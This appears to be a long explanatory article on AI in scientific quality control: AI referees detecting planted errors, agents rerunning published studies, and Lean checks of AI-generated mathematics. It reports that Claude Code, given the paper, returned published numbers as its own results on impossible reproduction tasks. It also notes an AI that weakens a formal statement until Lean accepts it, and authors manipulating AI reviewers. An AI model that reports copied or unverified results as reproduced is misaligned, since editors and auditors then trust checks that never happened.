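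Zubeldia and colleagues ran the most detailed test, on 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. An AI agent planted four types of error: faulty mathematics, inconsistent numbers, misrepresented citations and general problems, such as methods that contradict the results. Each type came in a subtle, a clear and a blatant version. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might be an equation whose units make no sense. The researchers spread each paper's errors over three copies, at most four per copy, and kept a fourth copy unaltered to count false alarms. With so few errors in each, the copies were closer to ordinary papers than the *BMJ* manuscripts with nine major errors.

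The choice of model mattered most. Given a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of detailed instructions, Claude's score rose to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%, but GPT-5.5's hardly changed.

Instructions mattered in earlier studies too. Xi and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a general review but did better when told to look for errors. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) also asked for ordinary reviews in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, which may partly explain the failure they report. GPT-5.5's results suggest that stronger models depend less on being told what to look for.

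Tools helped with errors that are hard to find by reading alone. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, always retrieves the cited papers and checks the manuscript's claims about them. It found 47% of the misrepresented citations in astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, three other systems found nearly 60%, apparently because the models' training had already covered the literature.

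Although the researchers were testing their own system, they fixed its design the day before the astrophysics papers appeared. The scoring was weaker, because a panel of three language models decided which errors each review had found, and the researchers compared the panel with a human annotator on only one paper. But the panel had a description of each planted error, and recognising a known error in a review is much easier than finding it in a paper.

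Omissions seem particularly hard to detect. Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and in all seven he had deleted information. A checklist might help, as one helped junior researchers find missing details in trial reports.

Planted-error tests can also overstate how well a system finds errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes another such benchmark, notes that a system could find the original paper online and compare it with the altered version.

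These benchmarks mostly compare AI systems with one another, not with people. Comparing their best scores with the quarter to a third of serious errors that human reviewers found in the medical trials would be misleading, because the errors were of different kinds. A few studies compare AI systems and human reviewers directly. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify some flaws of this sort. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports a recent analysis in which GPT and Claude caught many more errors in medical studies than human reviewers did. The best models therefore probably detect more errors than the typical reviewer, at least when the errors are visible in the text.

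### Whether demands for revision were false alarms

Before planting any flaws, Hamroun had the four models review the same 200 articles unaltered. The articles had all appeared in 2026, in 20 journals that included *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun takes this as a sign of low specificity, since the journals' editors had already accepted the articles.

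That reading depends on the published articles being sound, and audits of other published papers suggest that some were not. A reviewer may also reasonably request major revision without claiming that a paper is wrong, for example to get another experiment or a more cautious conclusion. Editors often request major revisions of papers they later publish.

Even so, errors in the articles can't explain most of the demands. If a quarter of the articles had a substantive mistake, and all four models demanded major revision or rejection of every one of them, that would account for 200 of the 605 demands. The other two thirds would still be directed at articles without such a mistake.

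One of the four models recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the 200 articles, and another did so for all of them. These two models therefore disagreed about 165 articles. If each article had one right verdict, they were wrong about at least 41% of the articles on average. The other two models must have recommended major revision or rejection for an average of 92.5% of the articles.

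Many of the demands were therefore probably unjustified, but 75.6% is not a false-alarm rate. Specialists would need to check the reasons behind each demand to calculate one. Zubeldia and colleagues came closer by checking the specific objections that systems raised about unaltered papers. They used model panels and, for mathematics and numbers, computer calculations. Most systems had false-positive rates under 10%, although these rates exclude vague objections and matters of opinion.

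The two results are compatible. Nearly every paper has real shortcomings, so a model can make mostly correct objections and still give a poor verdict by treating minor problems as major ones. An editor could use such a model to find possible errors while ignoring its recommendation.

### Predicting editors' decisions

Other studies have found AI reviewers too lenient. *All Accept No Reject* (2026) compared the decisions of six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts with those of human reviewers. GPT-5 and o3 accepted close to the human share, about 67%, while the other models accepted more than 98%. All six were very poor at picking out the manuscripts that the humans had accepted. A similar acceptance rate is weak evidence of skill, because a model that accepted 67% of manuscripts at random would agree with the human decisions 56% of the time.

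In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers missed errors and gave inflated scores. They also described figures they had not received, which suggests that some of their praise was not based on the paper under review.

How harshly a model rates papers can change from one version to the next. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash put 79% of 24 papers above the study's rating threshold, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from about ten weeks later, put 8% above it. Chance variation cannot explain this difference, since rerunning each model moved only five papers across the threshold for the first and three for the second. A journal that relied on a model's verdicts could become far more selective because the developer had updated the model.

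Models seem to predict some parts of the decision better than others. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting, concludes that a model can assess whether a finance paper is correct and clearly written, but not whether it is important.

Editors also reject sound papers that they find unimportant, so even a perfect judge of correctness would not predict their decisions very well. The NeurIPS experiments showed that human committees can't fully predict each other's decisions either. A model that learned to imitate past decisions would also learn their biases, such as the preference for positive results.

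Authors also have a reason to influence AI reviewers, and *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues) notes that some have tried to manipulate them. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that some of these systems can be swayed.

### Reviews that judges prefer

The most favourable results for AI come from studies that compare the quality of AI and human reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used every eligible submission to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. The 124 submissions had 134 human reviews, because ten received two. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated theirs as high or very high quality.

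Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each submission twice. It first had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, then a prompt written for the purpose and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. When GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript, the AI review won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons and the human review won none. Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten pairs without knowing which review was which, and also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

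King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Claims in the AI reviews were incorrect about a third as often as those in the human reviews. This is a rate per claim, so an AI review that made three times as many claims as a human review would contain about the same number of incorrect ones.

An AI judge from another company may still share Claude's preferences. King and Worthington tested for a shared preference in style by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and still concluded that the AI reviews were better on every measure. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the computational biologist Heng Li objects that AI models think alike, and that the former editors could not judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as a reviewer would. The editors' judgments also covered only ten pairs.

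The study did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or how science would change if many journals switched to AI reviews. It also planted no errors, so it can't show what share of a paper's mistakes either kind of review would catch. The judge would choose one review over the other even if both missed the same fatal flaw.

These reviews were also not meant for deciding what to publish. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, therefore calls the study a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help improve papers, and argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor with trusted human reviewers.

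### Why the comparisons disagree

The largest real-world trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. In a survey summarised by Li, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but named poor big-picture judgement, nitpicking and verbosity as the AI reviews' main weaknesses.

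Smaller studies have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two comparisons. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but editors at a cardiology journal mostly favoured AI. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on most criteria. In the study behind *CMU Paper Reviewer*, expert scientists judged each point in a review separately.

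| Comparison | Basis for judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington, 124 submissions | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | AI reviews much better |
| AAAI-26, 22,977 papers | Survey of authors | AI better in more categories |
| Cardiology journal, 40 manuscripts | Two editors, not told which were AI | AI better on five of seven criteria |
| *CMU Paper Reviewer* | Expert scientists | GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers |
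| *BMJ Open*, 119 articles | Points raised in the reports | Human reviews more detailed and varied |
| Lemberger and colleagues | Authors' ratings | Human better except on clarity and politeness |

King and Worthington reported the most favourable result. Their human reviewers were well paid and highly rated, so weak human reviewing does not explain it. A more likely reason is that they used a strong recent model at its highest reasoning setting. Models differ so much at finding errors that a result for one version of ChatGPT is weak evidence about Claude Opus 4.8.

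The studies also used different human benchmarks. King and Worthington usually compared the AI with a single reviewer. The CMU study compared it with the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, which is a harder test. That comparison may be more useful to a journal that consults three reviewers than to one that can find only one.

People who judge reviews also want different things from them. A long list of suggestions is useful to an author who is free to ignore most of them, as at rapidPeer. At many journals, authors have to answer every point, so a thorough review can mean weeks of extra work. Authors at AAAI did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, and Li thinks they would have been less positive if they had. He found no study of how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle. He acknowledges that authors may be biased toward whichever review requires less work.

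These studies changed the model, the human benchmark and the judges at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by giving the same pairs of reviews to authors, editors and AI judges.

### Whether several AI reviewers are better than one

If different models made independent mistakes, a journal could cheaply do better with many models than with any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the best-known measurement of how far their mistakes are from independent. Nine models from seven developers judged pairs of sentences, for example on whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

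Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors coincided, using a correlation that is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. For *k* models with an average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

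Choosing models from different developers does not eliminate shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that shared errors remained despite differences in model family, prompt style or training.

Neither study tested models on reviewing papers, but repeated runs of o3 on SPOT show a similar pattern. A single run found an average of 18.4% of the errors, by a slightly different measure, and four runs together found 37.8%. If every error had been equally easy to find and the runs had been independent, four runs would have found 56%. Different AI models reviewing the same paper also raise the same points much more often than human reviewers do.

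Even so, Litvak found that combining systems helped a great deal. The best system found 71 of his 100 errors, and the others found 22 of the 29 it missed. This doesn't contradict Kohli's result, because Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, whereas Kohli's models had to reach a majority, which excludes an error that only one of them notices.

Pooling every objection also pools the false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If five systems each raise two unfounded objections to a paper and none overlap, someone has to check all ten. Keeping only the objections that a majority of systems raise would remove most of the false alarms, but also many real errors that only one or two systems had found. An editor with time to check each objection would probably do better to pool them.

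A human checker may add more than another model would. In Kohli's main dataset, items that people found difficult accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Most of the models' shared mistakes must have had some other cause, so a person might have avoided them. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority human answer counted as correct.

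## AI agents that rerun published studies

A reviewer who reads only the manuscript can't tell whether the authors' code produces the published numbers. An AI agent can check by running the code. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out a long task. It reads the authors' instructions, installs the required software and runs the scripts. If a script fails, often because a package is missing or a file path exists only on the author's computer, the agent edits the script and tries again. It then compares the output with the published numbers.

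Rerunning published studies is slow work for people. *PaperRepro* (2026), which describes an agent that does it, notes that reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers. Running the code also exposes errors that are hard to spot in the text. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), agents reviewing data analyses found that some variables were never defined in the code and that some of the results reported did not match its output. Human reviewers had not mentioned these problems.

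### Rerunning the authors' code

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In a typical task, the agent must give one coefficient from a table, to three decimal places. The researchers removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the files and blocked web access, so the agents had to compute their answers.

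Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of tasks right, averaged over three runs. It got every task right for 78.0% of papers. Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of tasks right, and every task right for 35.8% of papers. Codex often could not get the code to run, and it gave no answer for 17.8% of tasks. About a quarter of the answers it did give were wrong. Newer models would probably do better.

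These figures measure how well an agent runs code that works, not the error rate in social science. The researchers first ran each paper's code by hand three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. The other ten tasks were known to be impossible because the data were missing. Agents would probably do worse on the incomplete files that many authors share. The selection also leaves out the case an auditor would most want to catch, in which the code runs but gives a different number from the paper.

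### Copying the published answer

One of the impossible tasks comes from a study of cheating on surveys. The shared data covered the German sample but not the US sample. If asked what proportion of the US respondents cheated, an agent should answer that there are no data. Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks in every run when they had only the data and code.

The researchers then repeated the test with the published paper in the folder.

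| | Claude Code | Claude Code with paper | Codex | Codex with paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 221 tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Whole papers | 78.0% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
| The 10 impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 90.0% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because the paper helped the agents understand the files. But on the impossible tasks, Claude Code was now right in only 19 of 30 attempts. When it was wrong, it tended to return the expected number from the paper as its own result.

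A check is informative only if its result could have differed from the original. A copied number will always match, but an editor would see it as a successful reproduction. Suppose a journal has an agent check 100 results, and the data for 20 of them are missing. At Claude Code's rate, the agent would report about seven of those 20 as reproduced, although nobody could have computed them from the files. The overall score doesn't reveal this problem, since it went up while the agent became a worse auditor.

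Another test suggests that agents use published answers when they can. The researchers gave the same two agents 28 social science papers from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench. Both agents scored 100% on its tasks when the files showed the papers' titles and authors. Without that information, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

The wording of the request can matter too. In a further test, the agents were given the paper and told to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 60.0%, while Claude Code scored 70.0%, no worse than with the paper alone. Ten tasks are too few for the smaller differences to mean much. A journal could still avoid the main risk by withholding the published results until the agent has reported its own.

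### Rebuilding an analysis without the code

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), first posted in April, describes a harder test in which agents could not see the published results. It reports that in early versions, agents that could see the results often copied them. In the final version, a language model extracted a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the description, the blank tables and the original data, but not the original code. It had to write its own code to fill in the tables, and a program compared its numbers with the published ones.

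The test used 48 papers in economics and political science that people had already reproduced in full. Seven combinations of model and software gave the right sign for between 75% and 91% of the coefficients they produced. Answering "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, also put over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) of the published value. Whole papers were much harder, and no combination earned the top grade on more than about a fifth of them. For a single number, that grade means an error of at most 2%.

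Many of the failures came from details that the papers left out. One dataset identified political parties by number, and the paper did not say which number meant the Democrats. One agent guessed 100, and another correctly guessed 200. A language model attributed the largest share of the mismatches to papers that described their code incompletely or wrongly. Human auditors confirmed 49 of the 53 mismatches they examined, but confirmed the model's cause for only 33 of those 49, so the breakdown by cause is rough.

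Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, report something similar for a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. Given the original study's code, newer versions of Claude Code and Codex both reproduced all 72 main coefficients. Given only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the exact numbers, though they got the sign and significance right for 69% and 78% of them. One obstacle was that a survey recorded missing household incomes as 999,996, and the 2014 paper did not explain how it handled them.

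An agent's failure to reproduce a paper's results is weak evidence against the paper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent, Faraday, failed on several papers whose results the researchers had good reason to trust. Agents' results also vary from run to run. When Kohler and colleagues reran the same agents on the same task, between a quarter and a third of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors.

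### Agents compared with human analysts

Before the agents tried the 2014 study, 73 human research teams had used the same data to test its hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on this question and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

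Claude Code tried about 53 regressions per run, roughly three times as many as Codex or the average human team. No agent's regression matched a human one on all 174 recorded choices, but the estimates were fairly similar, and in all three groups most regressions showed no clear effect. Researchers could therefore use agents to measure cheaply how much a result depends on the analyst's choices.

Twenty runs of one agent may still be less informative than analyses by 20 human teams. By a standard measure of overlap, two Codex regressions typically shared 70% of their choices, compared with about 45% for two human regressions. Both agents also rarely included countries in Eastern Europe, while a quarter of the human teams did. If a narrow choice of countries biases the answer, more runs will mostly repeat that bias.

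The agents' conclusions were less reliable than their estimates. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When the researchers told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20, although its estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number rose from 3 to 5. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code's reports often quoted a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support. Most of its reports under the slanted instructions did not, which left more room for a favourable reading. Anyone using an agent as a checker should therefore set that rule beforehand and look at the estimates as well as the conclusion.

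### Concerns about published physics papers

In physics, an agent can sometimes recompute a result from the underlying equations without the authors' data. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 do this for 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The agent came within 5% of the published value for 76% of the 571 numerical claims it tested. Although its instructions did not ask for criticism, it raised what Huang counts as substantive concerns about 47 of the papers (42%).

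Most of these concerns seem to have depended on doing the calculations. Huang counted 85 of the 88 concerns as emerging only after the agent had run something. In a blinded recount by language models, the share was 72%, because some concerns were already in the notes the agent made while reading. Peer reviewers rarely run calculations, so the agent may find problems they would miss.

The number of valid concerns is much less clear. Huang classified only 21 of the 88 as errors in a paper. Others were possible biases, missing corrections or cases where the agent's calculation seemed better. One person checked the classification afterwards, and Huang doesn't mention any confirmation by outside physicists or the papers' authors when describing the methods. When the agent reran 12 of the papers on a second machine, it raised overlapping types of concern for only seven.

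Outside evidence supports some of the concerns. One paper gave an energy difference in tungsten disulphide as 571 millielectronvolts. The agent calculated 429, which is closer to the experimental values of 400 to 410. Another paper reported a binding energy at least a thousand times too large to be plausible.

Huang also had agents study one paper on very small transistors in depth. They wrote a six-page critique with two objections to the paper's main claim, neither of which the journal's reviewers had raised. A reviewer of Huang's own paper noticed that the agents had misinterpreted one of the critique's own calculations. The two objections did not depend on that calculation, but the mistake shows that a correct computation can still lead to a wrong criticism.

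Experts have checked a few similar concerns in medicine, and most did not hold up. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes using an agent to reproduce 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. The researchers tested whether other defensible analyses would change the conclusions of the 579 findings that the agent reproduced in full, and their system flagged 55 (9.5%) as potentially serious. Experts reviewed ten flagged cases. In nine, the alternative analysis did not establish a change that mattered, and the tenth needed further review. Ten cases is a small sample, and a physics calculation may be easier to verify than a choice in epidemiology. But until physicists review Huang's concerns, it would be unwise to read the 42% as the share of papers with real problems.

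### What cheap reruns would catch

Reruns are best at catching errors introduced between the data and the published results. The agents' results exposed a small error in the 2014 immigration study, which gave a coefficient two significance stars when its test statistic justified only one. Reruns can also reveal that authors haven't shared everything a reader needs, unless the agent can fill the gaps from the paper. In the cancer study, the agent failed to reproduce 420 of 2,190 claims. Missing or changed data explained about 60% of these failures and the agent's errors about 11%.

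Agents can also check far more papers for fragile analyses than human teams could practically check. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents to test 324 papers on events such as changes in short-selling rules. The agents re-estimated each paper's main claim under many combinations of defensible choices, 62,409 in all. Among papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of the new estimates had the same sign as the original, but only 25% were also significant at the 10% level. In 16% of these papers, a single choice decided whether the claim held up. Gao and Xiao note that human teams took an average of 13 days to reproduce and test one paper. At that rate, one team would need more than 4,000 days to test all 324.

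The 25% average probably overstates how fragile the papers are. The agents found the authors' data for only eight papers and rebuilt the rest from current databases. They reproduced 42% of the original estimates, and the average for the papers with reproduced estimates was 41%. Gao and Xiao also warn that a true effect can lose statistical significance when an alternative analysis adds noise. If journals required every result to survive every check, authors might report only the checks their results passed.

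Like any reproduction, a rerun keeps any flaws in the original data, from badly worded survey questions to invented values. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) argues that failures to reproduce an analysis are more common than fabrication and easier to deal with. An agent with the raw data could look for signs of fabrication, such as the copied blocks of values that Carlisle found in trial spreadsheets, but that is a different task from rerunning the original code.

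A rerun also cannot show whether an effect would appear in a new sample. In SCORE, the rate of reproduction from shared data and code was 91%, and the rate of replication was about half. If those rates applied to the same papers, at least four in five of the findings that failed on new data would still pass a rerun.

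## Checking AI-generated mathematics

A mathematical proof does not depend on hidden data, so a computer can in principle check every step. This became important in 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them. The proof language Lean can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but people still have to work out what it proves.

### How Lean checks a proof

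To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). In Lean, the author first writes a formal statement that if *a* and *b* are each twice some whole number, then *a* + *b* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The proof has to supply *k*, which is *m* + *n*, and justify the equation 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). It can justify the equation by citing a theorem from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked.

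A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the theorems cited, and rejects the proof if a step is missing or wrong. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Writing formal proofs used to take years. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

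A reader of a Lean proof still has to trust the kernel, the program that checks it. In August 2026 Lean's creator published a post-mortem on a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false statement through, although Lean's website advertises that Lean "guarantees absolute correctness". The usual protection is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages.

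A proof can also rest on added assumptions. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so anyone can "prove" a theorem in one line by declaring it an axiom. This is easy to detect because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

### Matching the formal statement to the claim

Checking that the formal statement matches the one in the paper is harder. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless author might state this in Lean for all natural numbers, which include zero there. That statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

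That mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement and the missing proof would give it away. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Suppose a paper claims that every prime number above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. This is false, because 5 leaves a remainder of 5. An AI translating the claim decides to add that 3 does not divide *n*, which is true of every prime above 3, but it leaves out the "not":

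```
theorem remainder_one (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n.Prime) (h₂ : 3 < n) (h₃ : 3 ∣ n) :
    n % 6 = 1
```

The theorem now covers only primes above 3 that are divisible by 3. There are none, so Lean will accept a short proof that they all leave a remainder of 1, or that they all leave a remainder of 4. The paper's false claim would appear beside a valid Lean proof, and only someone who read the theorem's three conditions would notice the problem. An AI that revises its translation until Lean accepts it may be especially prone to such mistakes, because a faithful translation of a false claim can't be proved.

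A Lean expert would spot this error in seconds, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

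This is a fair argument for a theorem that mathematicians had already proved on paper, since a wrong entry would probably have made the list false and the proof impossible. It is weaker for an open problem, because if nobody knows whether the original claim is true, a successful proof may just mean that the translated claim is easier to prove than the original.

### When the written proof differs from the formal one

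A valid Lean proof can also accompany a faulty written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of the true claim that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

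They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. One estimate in the manuscript bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, and its proof follows a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. A reader who only wants to know whether solutions can break down can rely on the Lean proof. But mathematicians often use intermediate results from one another's papers, and anyone who used the four-derivative estimate would be relying on a result that Lean had not checked.

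### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, which filled 249 pages according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people used the company's model to prepare the manuscripts, and the same model then formalised each argument. A much less complete release followed on 6 October, when the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model.

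*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarised the release four days later. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

By Buzzard's count in November, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the accompanying code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before it had finished formalising everything. But a reader who saw "Lean code available" could easily have assumed that Lean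 had checked the main theorem.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. One of the three concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, involving Weil classes on abelian eightfolds.

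A wrong sign can invalidate a proof, because proofs often need two terms to cancel. If an argument relies on *x* − *x* being zero and the correct expression is *x* + *x*, every step that depends on that zero fails. No one had formalised any of the three manuscripts. Trying to do so would probably have exposed the error, because Lean can't accept a step with the wrong sign.

Another 14 proofs needed repairs in the first four days, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. In mid-November Buzzard still counted three withdrawals. OpenAI corrected the record much faster than journals usually do. The median retracted clinical trial in the retraction records stood for 21 months. OpenAI was both author and publisher, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to act.

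### Why three in 722 is a minimum

The three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts (0.4%) don't show that the error rate is low, because experts had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

As with retractions, the count depends partly on how hard people have looked. Suppose that by the time of the withdrawals, experts had read 36 of the manuscripts (5%) closely enough to find any fatal error. Three failures among those 36 would suggest a rate of about 8%. If they had read half of the manuscripts that closely, the same three failures would suggest 0.8%. Choosing between these figures requires knowing how much experts had read. The higher one would not be unusual, given that MathArena's audit found major errors in 6% of recent preprints.

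Reading the rest will be slow. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow mentions complaints that the manuscripts are badly written. He assumes a new proof is wrong and works through it until he is convinced otherwise. Even so, he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated human-written proofs and trusted that other people had read them.

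The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake. Results that depend on one another tend to fail together, and some of the release's most important results depend on others. A manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release. If each of the three arguments had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the final result would have about a 14% chance of relying on an error.

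A single error rate would be misleading, because a theorem checked in Lean is far less likely to be wrong than one proved only in prose, provided the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem. But a missing Lean proof is not a sign that a result is doubtful, because some results are hard to formalise. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow asked why some of OpenAI's results had no Lean proof. He explained that facts about running time that no paper would bother to prove can be very laborious to formalise. One of the results he asked about was a major one, that algorithms with very little memory gain nothing essential from making random choices. OpenAI had added a Lean proof of it by the time he published the post.

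### Proving a result again

Mathematicians can also check a theorem by finding another proof. This happened quickly with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero.

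In late October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks very slowly towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the manuscript. The difference doesn't affect the main claim, since either bound refutes the hypothesis.

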